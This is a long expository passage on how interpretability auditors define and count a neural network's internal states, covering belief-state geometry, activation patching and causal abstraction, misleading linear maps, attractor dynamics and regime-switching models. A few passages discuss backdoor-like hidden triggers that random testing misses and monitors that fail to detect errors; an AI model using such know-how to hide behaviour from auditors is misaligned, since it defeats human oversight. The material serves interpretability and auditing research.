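The source in which 0 never follows 0 has two hidden states, one after a 1 and one after a 0. In the long run it spends two thirds of its time in the first, so an observer who has seen nothing starts from η = (2/3, 1/3). A single 0 changes this belief to (0, 1) and a single 1 changes it to (1, 0). This gives three belief states. The starting one never recurs, and the other two are the causal states.

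With other sources, the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on one such source, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Mess3 has infinitely many belief states. When we plot them in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

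Shai and colleagues then looked for this pattern in the transformer. For every input, they recorded the activation a (64 numbers) at the end of the residual stream, computed the ideal belief b, and fitted a linear map b ≈ Wa + c. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the fit was not an artefact of the method.

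Another of their sources emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The transformer was therefore keeping information that would matter only for later tokens. However, the whole pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, so an auditor who read just the last layer would have treated states with different futures as the same state.

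These sources had three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states of natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form. A network can also predict well without representing belief states linearly. They mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that does this and still solves the task with the random bits perfectly.

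Ehrlich and colleagues extended the work to sources made of agents that react to one another's outputs. If the agents start out independent, the probability of any combination of their hidden states remains the product of their separate probabilities, so a network can track each agent separately. Transformers trained on the joint record of two agents did this. A linear map recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs occupied separate subspaces of the residual stream.

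The saving from keeping separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of agents. In one experiment, the belief about each agent was a list of nine probabilities, eight of them free because the nine add up to 1. For five agents, the separate beliefs have 40 free numbers, while a single belief about all the combinations would have 9⁵ − 1, or 59,048. With three to five agents, the transformers used about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs needed. An auditor could report that such a model's belief about one agent had returned to an earlier value while its belief about another had changed.

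The result depends on which tokens are in the record, and leaving out one side of an exchange can make the states more complicated. When Ehrlich and colleagues left out one agent's actions, the ideal belief no longer split into separate parts and took up about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers' representations also grew, from 16 dimensions to 27 on average.

### Counting states in a continuum

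Counting the belief states means little if there are infinitely many. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, and tosses it forever. The belief about which coin it is depends only on the lead, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Every lead gives a different belief, so there are infinitely many belief states. But a lead of 12 already makes the first coin more than 99% likely, and larger leads change the belief very little. An auditor who ignored differences in probability of up to 0.01 would need at most 25 groups of states.

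For Mess3, the number of groups keeps growing as the groups get narrower. If a set of beliefs has dimension d, the number of groups of width ε needed to cover it grows roughly as ε^(−d). Making the groups a tenth as wide multiplies their number by about 100 if the beliefs fill a flat triangle, and by less if they form a fractal with a lower dimension. The dimension depends only on the source, but the number of groups also depends on the ε the auditor chose, so a report of the number has to include ε.

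Closeness does mean more between beliefs than between raw activations. The probability of a continuation w is the average of its probabilities from each hidden state, weighted by the belief. It follows that

Σ_w |P(w | η) − P(w | η′)| ≤ Σ_i |η_i − η′_i|,

where w runs over all continuations of any one length. For example, if two beliefs differ by 0.01 in two entries and agree in the rest, no future event differs in probability by more than 0.01 between them. Distances between activations carry no such guarantee.

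However, the inequality limits the difference only on average over futures, so a rare token can magnify it. Suppose one belief gives some hidden state a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.01. If the next token is 1,000 times as likely in that state as in the others, the two probabilities become 0.09 and 0.91. A difference that an auditor had dismissed as negligible would then dominate the model's predictions.

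### States that differ only on rare continuations

An auditor could reasonably object that a distinction which shows up only in such rare cases is useless in practice, since no affordable test would reveal it. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme case in cumulative Connect-4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. They show two boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that separates the boards has four moves, but others need as many as 30. Vafa and colleagues put the number of 29-move continuations that fail to separate them at about 8.8 × 10²⁷. (That must be too high, because seven columns allow only 7²⁹, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴, sequences of 29 moves, but an auditor could not try even a small fraction of the smaller number.)

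The problem is worse with 1,000 rows. No continuation of fewer than 1,000 moves separates an empty board from one with a single disc in the first column. A model that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would still choose a legal move in more than 99% of states.

One reply is that rarity depends on how far ahead we look. Every game played to the end separates those two boards, because one fills up a move earlier than the other. The auditor can also make a weaker claim that weights continuations by how often they occur. If n continuations drawn at random from ordinary use reveal no difference, the auditor can be 95% confident that a difference would appear in fewer than about 3/n of all such continuations. Thirty samples, the number in the taxi test, rule out only differences that appear in more than about 10% of continuations, and it would take about three million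 to rule out those that appear more than once in a million.

This reply works when the rare continuations are unimportant, as in most differences of wording, but it fails when somebody can choose the continuation. Suppose a model has read an instruction to behave differently after a certain five-token phrase. Its state differs from that of a model that hasn't read the instruction, and this difference may be exactly what the audit is meant to find. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, so random sampling would almost certainly miss the phrase, but a user who knew it could type it at any time.

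A directed search is more likely to find a difference between two states. The chess adversary found illegal moves in models that almost never made them in ordinary play. On a balanced-bracket task, the search by Weiss and colleagues found ten counterexamples for one network, while random sampling found two. An auditor could adapt either method to search for a continuation that makes the model's replies to two histories diverge. One such continuation would prove that the states are different, but no finite search can prove that they are the same. An auditor who reports that a state has returned should therefore report how many continuations were tried, how long they were and how the search chose them.

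## States defined by causal role

Testing continuations changes only the text that a network reads. An auditor with access to the activations can also change those directly, and ask what an activation does inside the network. Write F(x; h) for the network's output on input x when the auditor overwrites the activation at one site with h. Two occurrences, with activations h₁ and h₂, have the same causal role if

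F(x; h₁) = F(x; h₂) for every input x that matters.

This is an equivalence relation, so it partitions the activations. A recurrent network's hidden vector holds everything the network retains about the past, so replacing the vector has the same effect as replacing the history. At any such site, the criterion adds nothing to behavioural equivalence. It becomes informative when the auditor replaces only part of what the network holds, such as one of the parity tracker's two numbers.

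### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the auditor runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. The auditor then copies an activation from the source run into the base run and lets the base run continue. Researchers also call this copying step activation patching (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Finally, the auditor makes the corresponding swap in a proposed algorithm and checks whether its output agrees with the network's.

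Suppose the proposed algorithm for the parity tracker has one variable, P, which starts at "even", flips at every "a", and gives the answer at the end.

1. The base is aba. After two letters the tracker is at (−1, 0.2) and P is odd. Without any intervention, the final output is "even".
2. The source is bbbb. At its end the tracker is at (+1, 0.4) and P is even.
3. The auditor copies the first number from the source into the base after two letters, which gives (+1, 0.2). The last letter, a, takes the tracker to (−1, 0.3), and it outputs "odd".
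4. In the algorithm, the auditor changes P from odd to even at the same point. The last letter makes it odd, so the algorithm and the tracker agree.

Copying the second number instead gives (−1, 0.4) and then (+1, 0.5), so the output is still "even". Under this criterion, two occurrences that differ only in length count as the same state.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

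IIA = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps).

The tracker scores 1 if the auditor claims that the first number holds P. It still scores about 0.5 on random pairs if the auditor claims that the second number does, because half the sources have the same parity as the base, and for those the algorithm predicts no change. An IIA of 0.5 is therefore no evidence for the claim here, and an auditor needs to compare any score with the score from a swap that does nothing.

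Trained networks rarely store a variable in one number. Suppose we rotate the tracker's plane by storing (p + l)/√2 and (p − l)/√2, where p and l are the original two numbers. If we copy the first stored number from the end of bb into the end of ab and convert back, we get p = 0 and l = 1.2, for which the tracker has no defined output. The auditor has to undo the rotation before swapping. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent. It rotates the activation, swaps a few coordinates, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed.

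Geiger and colleagues describe a network that received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work found no groups of neurons that played the roles of these two intermediate results, but found both after rotating the activation space.

### The triviality argument

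Letting the auditor choose the map between network and algorithm raises an old problem in philosophy. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. If he was right, a rock implements the parity automaton, and we learn nothing about a network by saying that it does too.

The argument relies on defining the automaton's states after the fact. A rock's physical condition is slightly different at every moment. To make it pass through the states even, odd, odd and even, we define "even" as its condition at the first or fourth moment and "odd" as its condition at the second or third. We can do the same with the tracker's second number, which only counts letters and takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the string aba. If we label 0 and 0.3 "even" and 0.1 and 0.2 "odd", the number appears to track parity.

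Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that such states are arbitrary disjunctions. He also objects that the system does not satisfy the right conditionals, because an implementation must make the right transitions even in cases that did not occur. For example, on the string aaa, the second number takes the same four values, but the correct states are even, odd, even and odd, so our labels are wrong at the last two steps.

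In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied with a weaker result: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. An auditor who has only the log of one conversation could fit labels to it just as freely, as with the "Tuesday state". Running the network on other inputs rules out many of these labellings.

A system can satisfy every conditional that defines a set of causal roles without computing the corresponding function. For example, we can call a tape that records every letter it receives "even" when it contains an even number of a's and "odd" otherwise. An even tape that receives an a becomes odd, and every other conditional holds too, although nothing has computed parity. A transformer's activations are a little like this tape, because different prompts almost never produce the same vector.

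Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial state automaton, whose states are lists of components instead of single items. To implement one, a system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The parity tracker implements an automaton with one component for parity and one for length, but the tape does not, because every letter on it contributes to both and no part holds either alone. Brown objects in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation* that these automata are too powerful, because they can perform any computation in one step, and that they do not show an algorithm clearly. Requiring several components therefore helps only if the proposed algorithm also has intermediate steps worth testing.

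### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make the requirement more precise using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, τ a map from the network's states to the algorithm's, and ω a map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The two models agree if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

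for every permitted intervention i, where Run gives the values that result from carrying out the computation. For the tracker, τ keeps only the sign of the first number, and ω turns "set the first number to +1" into "set P to even". Intervening on the tracker and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A constructive abstraction locates them by assigning each one its own block of the network's variables. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a translation, such as a rotation. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm then depends on which translations the auditor allows.

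### Triviality with unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the auditor allows every reversible map, any network implements any algorithm for a task it solves. The proof also assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer preserves all information about the input;
- every possible output can result from some activation at each layer;
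- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order.

Roughly, each input has its own activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover whatever value the algorithm needs. For each output, there is also an activation that produces it, so the map can turn every swapped combination into an activation that gives the predicted answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, much as the person grouping the tapes counted the a's.

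Their experiments show that such maps occur in practice. In the task they used, a language model reads that two people found something and one of them gave it away, and must name the recipient. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

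Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise examining how accuracy trades off against the map's complexity. They also emphasise generalisation. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map's accuracy on the test sentences was low. Testing a map on new names takes little effort, and an auditor should do it before trusting a high score.

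Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition, even with unrestricted maps, because such a map still lets someone control the network in principle. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, so implementation alone isn't enough. For example, a model's way of checking whether a price falls in a range should still work when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict behaviour on variants of a task. They also stress how hard the extreme maps were to learn. But in the main task that Sutter and colleagues tested, this difficulty affected one of the three algorithms, and the other two aligned almost perfectly.

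Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a non-linearly encoded causal variable. This is only weak evidence for using linear maps, because the many studies they cite looked for linear variables.

### Linear maps can also mislead

Even a linear, reversible map can make a property the tracker doesn't use look like a cause. Suppose an auditor describes the tracker's activations by two new coordinates, l and p + 10l. The base bb ends at p = 1 and l = 0.2, and the source bbbbb ends at p = 1 and l = 0.5. If the auditor copies only the length coordinate l from the source into the base, p + 10l stays at 3, so p becomes 3 − 5 = −2 and the tracker outputs "odd", although both strings are even. The answer flips because raising l while holding p + 10l fixed lowers p, but the auditor might conclude that the tracker treats long strings as odd.

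Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this happens in language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They deliberately tested the false rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Pythia-1b does not follow this rule, but after a rotation and then a linear map of two coordinates, copying one coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man made plural verbs more likely.

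Their second case is more worrying because the proposed variable was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and researchers had suggested that it represents whether to carry a one. Rotations failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. Copying the variable's value from a sum without a carry could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting the whole two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The model could evidently add without the subspace, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that a model may compensate for a deletion, so a small drop is strong evidence but not proof that it was not using the subspace.

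As a check, they also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For genuine agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, ordinary activations already lay in the region that produced the matching verb. For the parasite features, both groups of ordinary activations lay in a region where moving them did not change the output, so the swap had to push them out of that region to have an effect. The same difference appears in the tracker, where the odd strings are already on the "odd" side of zero, but the long even strings are on the "even" side with the short ones.

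### Two mechanisms for one task

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found two different sets of internal states in models that behaved almost identically. They trained language models, usually starting from the pretrained Pythia-160M, to give the order of three or five objects after each in a series of rearrangements. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements. Every rearrangement is a combination of swaps of two objects, and its parity is even or odd according to the number of swaps. The parity of the current order is the sum of the parities of all the rearrangements so far, modulo 2. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity.

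The models learned one of two mechanisms. In the associative mechanism, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence, so that after layer l a position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ = 128. In the parity-associative mechanism, the model computes the parity of the order in its early layers, then computes the rest of the order by combining stretches as in the associative mechanism.

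To distinguish the two, Li and colleagues took a clean sequence and a corrupted one that differed only in the first rearrangement. While the model processed the corrupted sequence, they replaced its activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one, with those from the clean run. They measured the effect by

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

where LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. An NLD of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

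In the associative models, the stretch that had to be patched to restore the answer grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected from the mechanism. The other models showed the same pattern when the two final orders had the same parity. When the parities differed, patching after the early layers restored only part of the answer and left the predictions with the wrong parity, because the last position had already received the parity of the corrupted sequence.

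Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In the parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity from fairly early layers, and some early attention heads concentrated on odd rearrangements. These models' representations of the six orders of three objects formed a triangular prism, with parity along one axis and three clusters in the plane perpendicular to it. In the associative models shown, the probe could not read the parity at any layer, though it could at the last layer in a few others. Li and colleagues warn that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient for the mechanisms, so the real computations may be more complicated.

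The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they weren't. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative mechanism.

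On sequences up to about the training length, both kinds of model are almost always right, so judged by behaviour they have the same six states, one for each order of three objects. Internally, the associative models have one variable with six values, while the parity-associative models have two variables, one with two values and one with three. In a parity-associative model, an auditor could say that the parity had returned to an earlier state while the rest of the order had not. In most of the associative models, the same statement would describe the orders correctly but would not correspond to a separate part of the computation.

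The behavioural list is enough to predict answers on sequences like those already tested, and it applies to both kinds of model. An auditor who wants to build a monitor, intervene on the model or predict its failures needs the internal list. Both kinds of model become unreliable on sequences longer than roughly the training length, but the parity-associative models keep getting the parity right for longer than the whole order. A monitor that read only the parity would therefore detect no problem when the model had already started giving wrong orders. In an associative model, the same monitor would usually find no parity to read, and an auditor who had tested only short sequences could not tell from the answers which kind of model it was.

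### Activations the network never reaches by itself

A swap can also produce a combination of values that no input would. Suppose we take the first number of the tracker's activation after it reads the string a, and copy it into the activation before the tracker has read anything. We get (−1, 0), which represents an odd string of length zero. The tracker ignores the length, so this does no harm. But if the tracker also had a rule that made it output "error" at exactly that activation, the swap would trigger the rule, and an auditor would report an error state that the tracker never enters when it processes text.

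*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a component like this a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an intervention. It calls a patched activation divergent if it falls outside the natural range of the class the intervention was meant to produce. Some divergence is harmless, as in the ordinary tracker, and some is "pernicious" because it gives a false picture of the network's normal mechanism. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), *Addressing divergent representations* found that divergence is common in activation patching, DAS and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders. The 2025 paper also proposed a training penalty that reduces divergence overall, without singling out the pernicious kind.

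*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models (models that score the outputs of other models), has an automatic check. It computes the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. This is a distance from the mean that allows for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The library flags a patch if D is above 2, and treats it as pernicious if its effect is also at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. The threshold needs care. If ordinary activations follow a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, their typical distance from the mean is about √768, or 28, so without rescaling the check would flag almost everything. A large effect also doesn't show that a pathway is unnatural, since a genuine variable should have a large effect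 too.

A distance check can miss the opposite case, where the patched activation is ordinary for the network but unusual for the given input. Parasite features can work this way, because the steering direction they rely on may be active on other inputs.

Divergence also makes failed swaps hard to interpret. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* trained maps from one model's activations to another's. For three pairs of models, the mapped activation was closer to the correct activation than to 19 others in 45 to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. But inserting the mapped activations into the receiving model detectably affected the content of its output in only one pair, and that test had just 30 trials. The activations in the other two pairs may have had different causal roles, or the maps may have put them slightly outside the range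 that the receiving model can use.

For the tracker, an auditor can avoid the problem by choosing a base and a source of the same length. Every length above zero occurs with both parities, so swapping the first number always gives an activation that some string produces. In a language model, the auditor can match the two inputs in everything except the property under test, then look for a natural input whose activation is close to the patched one. If the natural input and the patch lead to different outputs, the swap has probably created a state that natural inputs don't produce.

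## States defined by dynamics

After a swap sets an activation to a value that no input would produce, the activation may move back towards its usual values over the next few steps, or it may stay where the swap put it. Under the dynamical criterion, which relies on this difference, two activations belong to the same state type if they end up in the same place when the network is left to run.

### Attractors and basins

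Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a system's state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine how the system will evolve, so that no other record of its past is needed. The state space is the set of all values these variables can take, and a trajectory is the series of states the system passes through.

A recurrent network updates its hidden vector h by h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t), where x_t is the input at step t. If the input stays at x, a fixed point is a vector h* that the update leaves unchanged, so F(h*, x) = h*. An attractor is a fixed point, or a larger set of points such as a loop, to which the network returns after any small push. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. A trajectory can't settle on two attractors, so every starting point that leads to an attractor belongs to exactly one basin.

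If we feed the parity tracker only b's, its first number stays constant while its second grows by 0.1 with every letter. The full vector therefore has no fixed point, and an auditor who looked for attractors would conclude that the tracker has no states. If we leave out the second number, there are too many fixed points. When we push the first number from +1 to +0.6, it stays at +0.6, so +1 and −1 are not attractors.

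Suppose we add a correction that moves the first number halfway towards +1 after each letter if it is positive, and halfway towards −1 if it is negative. After the same push, the number goes from 0.6 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on. The corrected tracker has two attractors, whose basins are the positive and the negative numbers. The correction also stops errors from building up. If every letter disturbed the first number by up to 0.1, ten disturbances in the wrong direction could move it from +1 to zero in the original tracker. In the corrected tracker, the error would never exceed 0.2, because the correction halves the existing error before the next letter adds at most 0.1.

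The basins depend on the input. If we feed the corrected tracker only a's, its first number alternates between +1 and −1 forever. The attractor is a loop of two points, and every starting value except zero leads to it, so even and odd activations share a basin. Trained networks can also settle into loops. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes trained networks that had one unstable fixed point for each input symbol and circled around it when the symbol was repeated. An auditor who reports a basin must therefore also report the input.

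### Finding fixed and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a numerical search for fixed points. The analyst holds the input at some value x*, often zero, and defines

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, x*)‖²,

where N is the number of entries in h. This is the squared distance between a hidden vector and its successor, divided by N. Starting from many activations recorded in ordinary runs, gradient descent changes h to make q as small as possible while the network's weights stay the same. A vector with q = 0 is a fixed point. One with a very small q is a slow point, where the network lingers. For the original tracker fed only b's, q is 0.1²/2, or 0.005, everywhere, so the search has nothing to follow.

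The next step is to find out what happens after a small push. Near a fixed point, a displacement δ evolves approximately as

δ_{t+1} = J δ_t,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to h. Each eigenvalue λ of J is the factor by which a displacement along one direction changes at each step. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, all small displacements shrink and the fixed point is an attractor. If some are above 1 and others below, it is a saddle, which draws the network in along some directions and pushes it away along others. The time constant

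τ = |1 / ln|λ||

is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks or grows by a factor of about 2.7. For the first number of the corrected tracker, λ is 0.5 and τ is 1.4 letters. For the original tracker fed only b's, λ is exactly 1, so a displacement never fades.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe two weaknesses of the fixed-point method. Theory guarantees that the linear approximation is qualitatively right only near fixed points with no eigenvalue of magnitude 1, although they report that this has caused little trouble in practice. The search also returns a list of points without indicating which one governs a given activation. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) finds the boundary between two basins by running the network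 from a point between two fixed points, checking where it ends up, and repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary.

### Networks that store bits

The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), includes an example network that stores three bits. Each of its three input channels occasionally carries a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the value of the latest pulse on every channel, so it has eight (2³) possible outputs.

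Later studies repeated the task with many networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found eight stable fixed points, one for each output, with saddles that route activity between them. In *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023), every network that learned the task well had eight stable fixed points, whatever its architecture. The dynamical and behavioural criteria therefore both give eight states if the auditor leaves out the saddles. The auditor can recognise saddles by starting the network near each fixed point, as *Universality and individuality* did. The network returned to the stable points, but from each unstable point it could move to two or more others.

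A network may return to a stable state only slowly after a push. Smith and colleagues also found eight fixed points, but two or three of the eigenvalues at each were typically within 0.025 of 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.975, the effect of a push would take about 40 steps to shrink to 37% of its original size. An auditor who waited only five steps would conclude that the network had not returned to the fixed point.

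### A line of states

Not every task produces separate attractors. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four types of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. The network they describe in most detail was trained on Yelp reviews. When they started it from a random activation and gave it no input, its activation almost stopped changing within a few steps. The search found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, and these lay along a curve.

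Positive words moved the hidden vector one way along the curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The vector's position along the curve was therefore a running total of the evidence. The time constant was about 1,000 tokens along the slowest direction and about 100 along the next two. The average review had about 175 words, so by the end the effect of the opening word would still be about 84% of its original size along the slowest direction, but only 17% along the other two.

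The network stays wherever along the curve its input leaves it, and returns to the curve if something pushes it off. Researchers call such a curve a line attractor. Counting basins gives one state, because every activation leads to the same curve. Counting fixed points gives about 500, but if the curve is continuous, more searches would find more points. An auditor could cut the curve where the output changes from negative to positive and report two states, but that boundary comes from the output, not the dynamics. Reporting the position along the curve is more informative.

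### Networks trained with noise

One objection to extracting an automaton from clusters of activations is that small errors might carry the network out of those clusters on longer strings. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) tested this in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*. They trained networks of 20 units on nine regular languages, including the language of strings with an even number of a's, and on addition in bases 2 and 4. During training, they added random noise to the input of each unit.

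The units in these networks apply the function tanh, which is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Noise of 0.1 in the input changes the output by about 0.1 when the input is 0, but by only about 0.001 when the input is 3. Training therefore pushed the units in use to the flat ends of the function, where their outputs are close to +1 or −1, and the activations formed compact clusters without any grid.

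For the language Tomita 3, the network had eight clusters. A given letter took all the activations in a cluster to the same next cluster, and minimisation reduced the eight clusters to the correct five-state automaton. The network therefore has eight states if we count the clusters it returns to, but five if we count only states that differ in behaviour.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández then tested 20 networks for each problem on strings of a million symbols, after training them on strings of at most 100. In the results they show for two languages, the networks' accuracy stayed at 100%. A standard LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3 and much earlier on the other language. They also started networks inside a cluster, added random noise of three sizes to the activation, and fed in every string of five symbols. The activations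 almost returned to the cluster centres within a few steps.

The two tests support each other. Even a million correct answers leave longer strings untested, but if the network also shrinks errors at every step, there is reason to expect correct answers on those strings too. The transformers that Adriaensen and Maene trained on parity lacked this kind of stability, since they matched the correct automaton on short strings and failed on longer ones. Random noise rarely points in the direction that would push an activation out of its basin fastest, so an auditor worried about deliberate interference should also search for that direction.

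### Why transformers resist the method

The search requires an update rule that is the same at every step and an input that the analyst can hold constant, and a standard transformer has neither. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes "vertical" trajectories, which follow one token through the layers, from "horizontal" ones, which follow the newest token at a fixed layer as the text grows.

Each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step from layer to layer, and GPT-2 small has only 12 steps. Theorists avoid this problem by studying simplified models that apply the same attention rule repeatedly. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, proves that the main attractor of one such model is a consensus, in which all the token vectors point in the same direction. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation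 in Self-Attention* (2026) finds a large family of fixed points in another model, where the tokens form clusters. A transformer that reached consensus would have lost most of the differences between its tokens, so a useful one presumably stops well before that point. These attractors describe a tendency of attention but don't give an auditor a list of states.

In the horizontal direction, from token to token, the key-value cache grows at every step, so it can't reach a fixed point. The newest activation at one layer isn't a full state because it leaves out the cache.

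*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes one basin for correct answers and another for hallucinated ones. Interventions at layer 20 corrected a hallucination in at most 29.2% of cases, against a baseline of 10.4%, but corrupted a correct answer in 58 to 67%. The paper infers that the hallucination basin is the more stable. However, the correct and hallucinated runs start from the same activation and separate when the software samples a different token by chance. The differing tokens remain in the model's input at every later step, and could keep the runs apart even if the activations had no tendency to return to a basin. To test for an attractor, an auditor could disturb an activation and then force the model to continue with the same tokens as in an undisturbed run. If the later activations converge with those of the undisturbed run, the network has corrected the disturbance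 itself.

Looped transformers are easier to analyse because both the update rule and the text stay the same from one pass to the next. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) studies one called Huginn, which starts its loop from random numbers and receives the text again on every pass. Its activations tend to approach a fixed point, but later tokens can settle before earlier ones, and the number of passes a token needs correlates only weakly with its position (0.14). An auditor who reads every token after the same number of passes may therefore compare settled activations with ones that are still changing. This could matter for GPT-6 Astra, if the report that it uses loops is right. Each text can have its own fixed point, though, so activations can settle for two texts without reaching the same state.

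### Switching between regimes

Instead of looking for places where activity stops, researchers can look for changes in how it moves. A regime is a stretch of processing during which activations evolve by one fixed rule. A switching linear dynamical system has K regimes, each with its own linear rule:

z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + c_s + ε_t, where s = s_t and ε_t ~ N(0, Σ_s),

P(s_{t+1} = j | s_t = i) = T_ij.

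Here z_t is the activation at step t, usually reduced to a few dimensions, and s_t is the current regime, a number from 1 to K. The matrix A_s and the vector c_s define the rule for regime s, and ε_t is noise with covariance Σ_s. T_ij is the probability of moving from regime i to regime j. Two occurrences belong to the same state type if the fitted model assigns them to the same regime.

Analysts can't observe the regimes directly, so they usually fit the model by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current rules and the whole sequence to compute the probability of each regime at each step. The second uses these probabilities to re-estimate T and refit each rule by least squares, weighting each step by its probability of being in that rule's regime. After many repetitions, each step gets the label of its most probable regime. Because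 the probabilities depend on both earlier and later steps, the same activation can receive different labels in two conversations.

A regime can reflect the current input instead of a state the network holds. The original tracker follows one linear rule for the letter a and another for b. A switching model with two regimes would fit this perfectly, but the regimes would correspond to the letters, and each would include both even and odd activations. The general equation of Smith and colleagues has a separate term for the input, but the versions for language models below do not, so differences in the text can show up as regimes in those versions too.

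In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) applied the method to eight language models. They recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence of reasoning, giving about 40,000 steps, and discarded the smallest changes. Forty directions accounted for about half the variance. A single linear rule predicted the next activation with an R² of 0.51, and a model with four regimes reached 0.68. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that some regimes may correspond to failures or misaligned reasoning, but the better fit alone doesn't show what any regime represents.

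### Regimes in reasoning models

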